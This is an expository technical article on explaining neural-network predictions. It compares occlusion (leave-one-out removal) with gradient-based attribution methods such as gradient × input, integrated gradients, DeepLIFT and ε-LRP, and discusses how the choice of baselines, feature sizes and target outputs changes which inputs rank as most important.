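# Occlusion versus gradient attribution for finding the few most important input features

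## What it means to find the most important inputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and occlusion and gradient methods are two of the oldest for neural networks. Occlusion removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods use the model's derivatives to score all the parts together in a few passes through the network. They therefore need far less computation on a large input, but they don't actually remove anything. Somebody who wants a short list of the most important inputs has to decide what to do when the two methods give different lists.

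Suppose a reader gives a language model a long article about a harbour bridge and asks when the bridge opened. The model replies "1932", and the reader wants to know which sentences in the article produced that reply. Here the *model*, f, is the language model, and its input, x, is the article. Each sentence is a *feature*, a unit of input that gets a score. The analyst chooses the size of the unit. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) mostly score sentences in *ContextCite*, but they note that documents, paragraphs or single words would also work. In an image, a feature may be a pixel or a patch.

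The *target output* is the number being explained. For a written reply, it is usually the log-probability that the model would produce exactly that reply, which is zero if the reply is certain and more negative the less likely it is. For an image classifier, it is usually the raw score of one class, called a logit. The *baseline* is whatever represents an absent feature. Analysts can delete a sentence, but a pixel must have some value, so they replace it with zero, an average, or its value in a blurred copy of the image. The *attribution* is the list of scores, one per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that they all depend on assumptions of this kind, and that a ranking is meaningful only alongside the assumptions behind it.

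An input can influence a model's answer without being evidence for it. If the model misreads a sentence in an article and gives the wrong year, that sentence influenced the answer, although nothing in the article supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding influential inputs "contributive" attribution and finding supporting ones "corroborative" attribution. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the passages relevant to a question, whatever the model had answered, and tested methods against evidence that people had marked by hand. On 20 of 24 models, the top-ranked passage matched the human marks more often under their own method than under occlusion, even though they had trained that method only on occlusion scores. The two methods roughly tied where a single passage could change the prediction a lot. Occlusion fell behind in other cases, including documents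 that contain the same evidence twice. These results don't prove that occlusion misjudged what influenced the model, because the human marks don't measure influence. Duplicate evidence is a real difficulty, though, and is discussed again below.

### Scores from removal and scores from slopes

The occlusion score of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i removed).

For the bridge article, this is the log-probability of "1932" given the whole article, minus its log-probability given the article without sentence i. The score is positive if the sentence made the reply more likely and negative if it made the reply less likely. Language-model researchers call the same quantity leave-one-out, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, describe it as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable of many notions of importance. Leave-one-out is still the standard that faster methods try to match.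 Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, define the problem as estimating the effect of removal, and then look for ways to avoid doing every removal.

The gradient of feature i is

∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at the actual input.

This is a slope: how fast the target output changes as xᵢ changes slightly. Its absolute value often goes by the name of saliency. Multiplying the slope by the feature's distance from its baseline bᵢ gives gradient × input,

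(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which is just xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ when the baseline is zero. The multiplication has a simple justification. If f were a straight line in xᵢ, then moving the feature from xᵢ down to bᵢ would lower the output by exactly the slope times the distance moved. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, accordingly describe gradient × input as a first-order approximation of what would happen if the input were set to zero. It is an estimate of the occlusion score, made without running the occlusion, and it is as good as the straight line is.

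Text needs one more step because words and sentences are not numbers. The network represents each word or sentence as a vector, and the analyst multiplies each entry of the vector by the derivative with respect to that entry, then adds up the products. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) ranked the sentences of film reviews this way.

### Three meanings of "most important"

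Looking for a short list makes sense because often only a few features matter. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the article had 98 sentences and two of them appeared to account for most of the reply. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the two separate effects, so a ranking of single sentences described the case well. Not every document is so obliging. Here is an invented one, with three sentences:

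- A: "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932."
- B: "Since the 1932 opening, tolls have paid for repairs."
- C: "This article is about the harbour bridge, not the tunnel beside it."

| Sentences removed | Log-probability of "1932" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.1 | |
| A | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| A and B | −5.0 | 4.9 |
| A and C | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 0.7 |
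| all three | −5.5 | 5.4 |

Removing sentence C changes the output more than any other single removal, lowering it by 0.5. Without it, the model has slightly lower confidence about which structure the question refers to. Occlusion always finds the most important single sentence in this sense because it tests the removal of each one.

Removing sentences A and B together causes the largest drop of any pair, 4.9, because it removes the year from the document. Yet A and B have the two lowest occlusion scores, and removing the top two sentences in the occlusion ranking, C and A, causes a drop of only 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the reply by at least a factor of two. By that rule, no sentence in this document is relevant, because removing C lowers the probability from about 90% to about 55%, and removing A or B alone changes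 it less.

If keeping the output means keeping its log-probability at or above −1, the smallest sufficient set is a single sentence, either A (−0.8) or B (−0.9). C alone is not enough, even though it has the highest occlusion score.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 methods that work by removing features. The catalogue includes all three aims, each with its own formula. Write f(S) for the output when only the features in S remain, and D for the full set. Single removal scores feature i by f(D) − f(D without i). Joint removal searches for a small set S that makes f(D without S) as low as possible, with either a fixed size k or a penalty on size. Sufficiency searches for the smallest S with f(S) ≥ t, where the analyst sets the threshold t.

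Testing every possible removal is easy only when features are removed one at a time. An article of 98 sentences has 98 single removals but about 68 million sets of five. In practice, people therefore rank the features individually, remove the top k together and measure the drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this method to compare two lists, which it does fairly, but it does not show that either list is the best possible. Occlusion is certain to win this comparison when k is 1, as they point out, but has no such guarantee for larger k.

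*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of the steps in models' written reasoning, notes that the smallest sufficient set need not be unique, as with A and B here. It also distinguishes keeping the same final answer from the stricter requirement of keeping the same probabilities. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes a set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed from the smallest sufficient set overall. For example, three sentences may be sufficient only together, so that none can be removed, even though a fourth sentence would be sufficient alone.

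A sufficient set can also be unnecessary. Sentence A is enough to keep the reply, but removing it barely changes the output, because B is still there. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output within some tolerance of the original, and as necessary if removing it brings the output within the same tolerance of what the model gives with no features. The two kinds of set can differ, but they must share a feature if the sufficient set stays sufficient whatever else one adds to it and the tolerance is less than half the gap between the full output and the empty one. If they did not overlap, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one untouched, and the output would have to be within the tolerance of both the full output and the empty one, which is impossible with a tolerance that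 small. In the bridge article, {A} is sufficient, {A, B} is necessary, and they share A.

Anyone judging a published list of important features should check which kind of test it passed. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the two usual tests. One removes the top k features and measures how much the prediction drops ("comprehensiveness"), and the other keeps only the top k and measures how much of the prediction remains ("sufficiency"). Sufficiency is scored by how much the prediction lost, so a lower score is better. Denil and colleagues ran a test of the second kind, in which a separate classifier labelled 83.1% of film reviews correctly from five extracted sentences, against 83.0% from the full reviews and 80.0% from five random sentences. The extracted sentences evidently held the sentiment of the review, but because a different model did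 the classifying, the result is weaker evidence of which sentences had influenced the original network.

So a request for "the most important inputs" is incomplete unless the person asking says whether they mean single removal, joint removal or sufficiency. That choice determines which method is suitable, how to test it fairly and how much computation it needs.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A bare gradient measures something different from all of these. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. A linear model predicts the capital C that they will produce in ten years:

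C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. The scores below use zero as the baseline.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | x₂ |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 | x₁ |
| Occlusion | 105,000 | 10,000 | x₁ |

(The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000. This is a slip, since ten times 1,000 is 10,000 and only that figure brings the total to 115,000.)

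Both rankings are correct. An investor with one more dollar to place should put it into x₂, where it returns ten, even though most of the $115,000 came from x₁. The gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed, while gradient × input and occlusion measure how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution. Local attribution is useful for finding the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier, for example. Molnar makes much the same distinction in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, between methods that use only the gradient and methods that compare the input with a reference.

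A gradient depends on the units of the input. Recording x₁ in thousands of dollars raises its slope to 1,050, which puts it ahead of x₂, but its contribution stays at $105,000. The contribution depends on the choice of baseline. If the investor would have put $95,000 into x₁ in any case, the natural baseline for x₁ is 95,000. Its contribution then shrinks to 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250, and x₂ ranks first.

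Gradient × input and occlusion agree on a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere, so a straight-line estimate of the effect of removing a feature is exact. Ancona and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline, all five methods they compare, including integrated gradients, give identical scores on a linear model. The three meanings of "most important" also pick out the same features. When every feature adds a fixed amount to the output, removing the k features with the largest amounts lowers the output most, and keeping them preserves the most of it. Disagreements between contribution methods that share a baseline therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

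### Where the methods and the starting claim come from

Both methods entered image recognition at the end of 2013. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, computed in a single backward pass. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. They motivated the ranking with a linear model, where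 the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. That is a reasonable starting point for pixels, which share one scale. The two investments differ in scale a hundredfold, so ranking by weight alone puts the smaller contributor first.

Ancona and colleagues concluded from their experiments that occlusion better identifies the few most important features, while integrated gradients better capture interactions between features. Integrated gradients average the gradient between the baseline and the input. If the "most important" features are those whose individual removal changes the output most, the claim about occlusion is true by definition, provided everyone uses the same baseline. If they are the few features that matter most together, the claim could be false and can only be tested by experiment.

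## Running occlusion

An analyst runs occlusion in five steps:

1. Divide the input into features.
2. Choose the baseline that will stand in for a missing feature.
3. Choose the target output.
4. Run the model once on the intact input, then once per feature with the baseline in that feature's place and everything else unchanged.
5. Subtract each altered output from the intact one and rank the features by the difference.

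This takes four runs for the three-sentence article about the bridge. The programming is easy, but the first three steps involve choices, and each can change which features rank highest.

Analysts often discard the sign of the difference, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes. For example, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) averages absolute changes to find which electrodes matter to a network that detects depression from brain recordings. This works for finding which features affected the output in either direction. But someone who wants to know why the model answered "1932" needs the features with the most positive differences, because absolute values mix evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

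### The size of a feature

Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares of several sizes. Only the bigger squares gave maps concentrated on the main subject. Because the network is nonlinear, hiding a hundred pixels together can change its output far more than the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, isolated the effect of patch size with a 224-pixel-wide picture of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. With a 19-pixel ball, the highlighted area was larger than the ball and grew with the patch, because a large patch can cover a small ball from many positions, and all of those positions get a high score. The analyst usually doesn't know in advance how large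 the relevant object is, so no single patch size is safe. In the paper's tests, changing the patch by one pixel barely altered the maps but still changed the measured accuracy of locating the object by about 10%.

Single words have the same problem as small patches. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token at a time from the inputs of three text classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on sentences from film reviews, 4.9 points on pairs of sentences and 1.1 points on passages of about 300 tokens. Deleting about half the tokens lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. These are averages, and accuracy changes only when a predicted label flips, so a particular word may matter much more. But a missing word can often be inferred from the surrounding text. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, predicted the word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on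 the dataset. Deleting subword tokens is likely to work even less well. If a tokenizer splits "Pomeranian" into three pieces, the model can probably still recognise the word without the last piece.

Small features give finer resolution. Shen and Melchior (2023), in *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, investigated why a model had flagged one galaxy's spectrum as abnormal. The spectrum had a calibration error across its whole blue end and narrow emission lines with two peaks where there should be one. Replacing single pixels picked up the double peaks but missed the calibration error, which was a gradual drift. A 64-pixel window marked the lines as somewhat unusual but didn't resolve the peaks or clearly show the calibration error. Shen and Melchior therefore ran several widths and reported each one separately. Overlapping the windows also helps but requires more runs. The EEG researchers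 moved a window of 50 time samples forward by 25 at a time, which reduced abrupt jumps between neighbouring scores.

A sensible first run occludes the smallest unit that means something to the reader of the list, such as a word or a sentence, and a second run occludes larger units.

### Hiding a feature in two frames or in all of them

In a video, the analyst also has to decide how long to hide the feature. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, found that this decision can reverse the conclusion. They wanted to know whether their networks use the left ventricle at all when estimating ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The networks take a 32-frame ultrasound clip of the heart. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each clip, when it is fullest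 and when it is emptiest.

They laid a 7 × 7 grid over the image and counted a cell as ventricle if more than 20% of it fell inside the tracing. They filled those cells with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the image, because a black patch in an ultrasound image is itself a signal. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells elsewhere. They also hid the area that an attribution map had marked as important, in case the network relied on something outside the tracing.

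| Network | Frames altered | Effect of hiding the ventricle, relative to the control | Clips where hiding neither the ventricle nor the marked area moved the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (a transformer) | the two traced frames | 0.95 | 95% |
| VideoMAE | all 32 | 2.0 | 62% |
| R(2+1)D (a convolutional network) | all 32 | 6.0 | 13% |

Hiding the ventricle throughout the clip moved VideoMAE's estimate twice as much as hiding the control area. A researcher who altered only the two traced frames would have reported that the model ignores the ventricle it is supposed to measure, because the other 30 frames supplied the missing information. Both experiments are sound, but altering two frames tests only whether the model needs the ventricle in those frames, not whether it needs the ventricle at all.

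Noise from the random filling doesn't explain the result. Han and Kim repeated the measurement with fresh random draws and put its reliability between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no noise. They are more cautious about the clips where the estimate didn't change, because the heart muscle around the ventricle may carry the same information. An unchanged estimate therefore doesn't prove that the ventricle plays no part in the computation.

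The same decision comes up with text, where an analyst can delete one mention of a name or every mention.

### The choice of baseline

A baseline is also a possible input value, so, as Ancona and colleagues point out, there is no way to tell a missing feature from one that has that value. If the baseline is black, occlusion gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even in a picture of a black cat. Zero is the usual baseline, partly because many networks produce an output near zero when the whole input is zero. Ancona and colleagues call this choice reasonable but arbitrary. Zero also doesn't always mean black. They scaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made zero a mid-grey.

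A bigger worry is that the altered input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if no useful information was removed, and the subtraction in step 5 can't separate the two causes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, then labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out a random half of every image in a large collection, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor"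 to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

Those experiments hid many patches together, and the bias gets worse as more of the input is hidden. Occlusion hides one feature at a time, so it is the mildest case, but it is still biased. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token, the filler used to make inputs the same length. The predicted probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890. A comma is very weak evidence of whether a film is good, so most of that drop is presumably an artefact.

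No common image baseline removes a feature's information without making the image less like the training data. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 baselines in *Back to the Baseline*. The existing baselines that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data, as the network represents it. Blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours, according to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), so a blurred feature can still affect the output and score too low. Zero and the dataset mean remove more, but they add uniform black or grey spots that the network may treat as evidence. Picard and colleagues got a better trade-off by optimising a baseline image for each network until the input to the network's last layer was zero. The shape of the hidden area can also leak the class, as Balasubramanian (2023)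 showed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. For example, a grey patch cut along a dog's outline still has the shape of a dog. Using a fixed grid of squares avoids this.

**Sampled infill.** Another approach is to fill the gap with something plausible. Sarpong and Commey regard this as the principled remedy, but it needs a second model, which also has to be checked. The infill can also restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes the snow, an image generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the snow appears not to matter.

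In text, Kim and colleagues asked BERT for likely words to fill the gap and averaged the classifier's output over them, weighting each word by its probability:

p(class | word i removed) = Σ_w p(w | other words) × p(class | other words and w).

Neutral words then scored 0.053 on average, against 0.175 with the padding token, but Pham and colleagues found a serious flaw in this apparent improvement. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average comes almost entirely from the original sentence. The score of "hot" is therefore close to zero whatever the classifier does with the word, and it stayed close to zero when they randomised the classifier's final layer. On all three datasets they tried, the words chosen by plain deletion also overlapped more with those people had highlighted than the words chosen by infill did. Infill measures what a word adds beyond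 what its context already predicts, so it is usually the wrong method for finding the words a model used.

**Masking a token.** *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* recommends a special mask token as a clean way to remove a word's meaning. Kim and colleagues rejected it for their classifiers because the token appeared in BERT's pretraining but not in the classifiers' own training. Both positions are reasonable, since the right choice depends on how the model was trained. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* avoids the problem by using a model that supports masked inputs.

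Some models allow **deletion**, which removes a feature and puts nothing in its place. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so Jain and colleagues could drop some of them. With parts of the flatworm missing, their transformer still classified the image as "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". Liaw and colleagues delete tokens from a language model through its attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use. Features can also be deleted inside a network. *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (2026) leaves one patch out of the average that a glaucoma classifier takes over all the patches of an eye scan. This needs no baseline, but it tests the network's encoding of the patch, which may already include information from neighbouring patches.

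Deletion is therefore the natural default for transformers. Convolutional networks need a baseline, and the best protection against a poor choice is to try more than one. For models that can't be retrained, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes a correction that needs little compute. A small linear layer, fitted on top of the model's outputs, maps its predictions on masked inputs back towards its predictions on the originals. Explanations of the corrected model scored better in the paper's tests. But because the layer is fitted as if every change in prediction were an error, it may also cancel some changes caused by a real loss of evidence.

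### The choice of target output

Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, as did the EEG researchers. The retinal study used a logit, and Liu and colleagues used the log-probability of the reply. Kim and colleagues used the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which for two classes is the difference between the two logits.

The choice matters most when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a review log-odds of 10 (in natural logarithms) for "positive", a probability of 0.99995. Here are the scores of three invented features:

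| Feature removed | New log-odds | Drop in log-odds | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| R | 16 | −6 | −0.00005 | −0.00005 |

Removing P cuts the odds by a factor of 20, yet the probability hardly moves. If the log-odds had started at 1, the same loss of 3 would have lowered the probability from 0.73 to 0.12. Log-probability is just as flat near certainty, so it doesn't help here. It is useful when probabilities are tiny, as they usually are for one exact long reply.

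The signed order is Q, P, R in every column because probability, log-probability and log-odds rise and fall together. Switching between them can't change the signed ranking for one prediction, but it can change a ranking by absolute value, where R comes first on log-odds and last on probability. It also changes averages over many recordings. An average drop in probability, as in the EEG study, tends to reflect the recordings on which the model was undecided.

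A single logit ignores the other classes. If removing a feature lowers the logit for "husky" by 2 and the logit for "wolf" by 3, the husky logit falls, but the husky logit minus the wolf logit rises by 1. This difference is the better target for explaining why a classifier chose one class over the other.

A single attribution score misses part of how masking changes a model's output. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tracked all the logits of audio classifiers as masks covered part of the input. Between 41% and 77% of the movement was off the straight line from the original output to the fully masked one, and a single score can't capture that part.

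### Signs of a misleading ranking

If every score is near zero, the input may contain redundant evidence, like the two sentences in the bridge article that each gave the year. Removing features in large groups tests for this. If removing a group causes a big drop although each of its members scored near zero, the group contains the evidence but no single feature in it is indispensable. If removing the whole article changes little, the model may not have needed it, perhaps because it had learned the year in training.

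Scores can be near zero because the input contains copies of the same evidence or because the features are too small. Merging neighbouring features and running occlusion again helps tell these cases apart. If clear scores appear, the features were too small. If they don't, but removing large groups of features still has an effect, the copies are probably far apart.

It helps to repeat occlusion with a different kind of baseline and compare the top few features, because a ranking that changes with the baseline suggests replacement artefacts. Jain and colleagues compared eight baseline colours for LIME, a related method that hides many regions at once. For ResNet-50, the top features under different colours agreed little more than random lists would. Another check is to give the model an input made entirely of the baseline. A neutral baseline should leave all the classes about equally likely,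 but Picard and colleagues found that their network confidently predicted some class for most of the baselines they examined.

Two bad baselines can also agree with each other, so it helps to run a control like Han and Kim's, which hides areas of the same size that shouldn't matter and measures how much the output changes. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), masking random regions usually hurt image classifiers less than masking the regions that seemed important. On a finer grid, random masking sometimes caused the larger drop, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the masked inputs were off-distribution. A feature that scores no higher than such controls doesn't belong on the list of important features.

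## Computing gradient attributions

A gradient method runs the model once forwards and once backwards, however many features there are, whereas occlusion runs it again for every feature. The backward pass is backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, but here it computes derivatives with respect to the input instead of the model's weights. The software keeps the intermediate values from the forward pass and works back from the target output. At each operation, it multiplies the derivative accumulated so far by that operation's own derivative. Where one value feeds several later operations, it adds the derivatives that come back from each.

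An invented network with two features, a and b, and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

h = ReLU(2a + b)

k = ReLU(a − 3b)

f = 3h + 5k

At a = b = 1, unit h receives 3 and outputs 3, with a slope of 1. Unit k receives −2, so its output and slope are both zero. The output f is 9. The derivative of f with respect to a is 3·1·2 + 5·0·1 = 6, and the derivative with respect to b is 3·1·1 + 5·0·(−3) = 3.

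A real model has many more routes, but the procedure is the same. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed this procedure on a short translation prompt. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds. The backward pass, which scored every token, took less time (0.027 seconds) because they skipped the derivatives for the weights.

### Three scores from the same derivatives

The absolute gradient and gradient × input are both computed from these derivatives. In the small network with a zero baseline, both scores are 6 for a and 3 for b, because the derivatives are positive and each feature equals 1.

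Both scores use the slope at one point, the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at b + α(x − b).

In integrated gradients, all the features move together from their baseline values to their actual ones as α goes from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens along this path.

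The scores have a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(b).

By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change in output, and each feature's score is the integral of its own term. If the output at the baseline is near zero, the scores add up to roughly the output itself. This let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

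Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not their ranking. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, gives each feature ½. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

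### Saturation

The case for averaging comes from functions that go flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. With an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, but occlusion gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. Gradient attribution therefore gives a score of zero to a feature responsible for the entire output, because changing it slightly has no effect.

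In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. With four steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, the calculation is:

| α | x on the path | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 1, the same as occlusion.

The original paper instead evaluates the slope at the end of each step, which here means at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Software usually treats the slope at the corner, x = 1, as zero, so only the first point contributes and the score is 0.5. For an even number of steps m, the shortfall is 2/m, so getting within 5% takes 40 steps. Midpoints are the better choice here and need no extra computation.

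Integrated gradients can still fail when the path stays in a flat region. In the network with features a and b, unit k stays off along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients give the same 6 and 3 as gradient × input. But removing b alone switches k on and raises the output from 9 to 11, so b's occlusion score is −2. Integrated gradients miss this effect because the path doesn't include an input with a present and b absent. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that flat regions in transformers cause the same problem, so both plain gradients and integrated gradients can score a token too low.

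### DeepLIFT and ε-LRP

Two other methods, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), also work backwards from the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that each is an ordinary backward pass with one substitution. Wherever the pass would multiply by the slope of a nonlinearity σ, it multiplies by a ratio instead:

| Method | Factor at a nonlinearity with input z |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(z) |
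| ε-LRP | σ(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) |

Here z̄ is what the same unit receives when the model runs on the baseline, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is then multiplied by the input, or for DeepLIFT by the input minus the baseline.

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So ε-LRP equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, and it also gives zero in the saturation example. DeepLIFT gets that example right in one backward pass. Between the baseline and the actual input, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, ½, in place of the slope and multiplies it by the change in the network's input, 2, to get the correct attribution of 1.

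ε-LRP fails with sigmoid units because a sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero. At z = 0.01, the output-to-input ratio that ε-LRP uses in place of the slope is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores concentrate on a few features as a result. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a short list of important features, because the faulty scores look like one.

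DeepLIFT is usually a good and faster approximation to integrated gradients. It fails where the network multiplies computed values together, as the gates of an LSTM (an older kind of network for text) do. Ancona and colleagues give the function

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 with a zero baseline, h is 4. The DeepLIFT scores are 4 and 4, which add up to twice the correct total, while the integrated gradients scores are 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. Attention in transformers also multiplies computed values, so this version of DeepLIFT is presumably a poor choice there too. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores from DeepLIFT or LRP.

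### Turning a token's gradient into one number

The backward pass returns a derivative for every entry of a token's embedding, and the analyst has to reduce these to one score. *ABLE* (2026) uses gradient × input with a zero baseline, which is the dot product of the embedding e and its gradient g. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use the norm (length) of g. They prove that, to a first approximation, it measures the largest change in output that a fixed-size nudge to the embedding could cause. They compare it with a third score, which they call "input × gradient" and compute as the norm of the entry-by-entry products of e and g.

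These can rank tokens in opposite orders, as two invented tokens with two-entry embeddings show:

| Token | e | g | Dot product | Norm of g | Norm of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, −3) | 0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The output is very sensitive to token A's embedding, but shrinking that embedding slightly towards zero wouldn't change the output, because the effects of its two entries cancel. The dot product is the right score for estimating the effect of removing a token, and it ranks token B first. The norms measure sensitivity and are never negative. Two papers that both report "gradient × input" for text may be reporting different quantities.

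Adding signed token scores to get sentence scores preserves completeness, so the sentence scores still sum to the whole change in output. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead adds absolute integrated-gradients scores and divides by the square root of the segment's length, so that long segments don't score higher just because they have more tokens. It separately measures how consistently a segment's tokens push the output in one direction. This approach suits finding segments with a strong influence in either direction, but the signed sum is still better for explaining one particular reply.

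### Choosing a baseline and a number of steps

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. The second condition matters because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can make it score near zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. The researchers suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero embedding for text. As with occlusion, a feature that already equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero.

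The all-zero embedding has worked badly as a baseline in some recent language models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues examined why a LLaMA-3.2 model predicted that the subject of a sentence was a "liberal". The plain gradient norm was largest for the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave far more weight to the earliest tokens. Near the zero baseline, where the input is almost blank, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first few positions, so the few steps there dominated the average. *GrAInS* (2025) nevertheless found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language and vision-language models, so the problem isn't universal.

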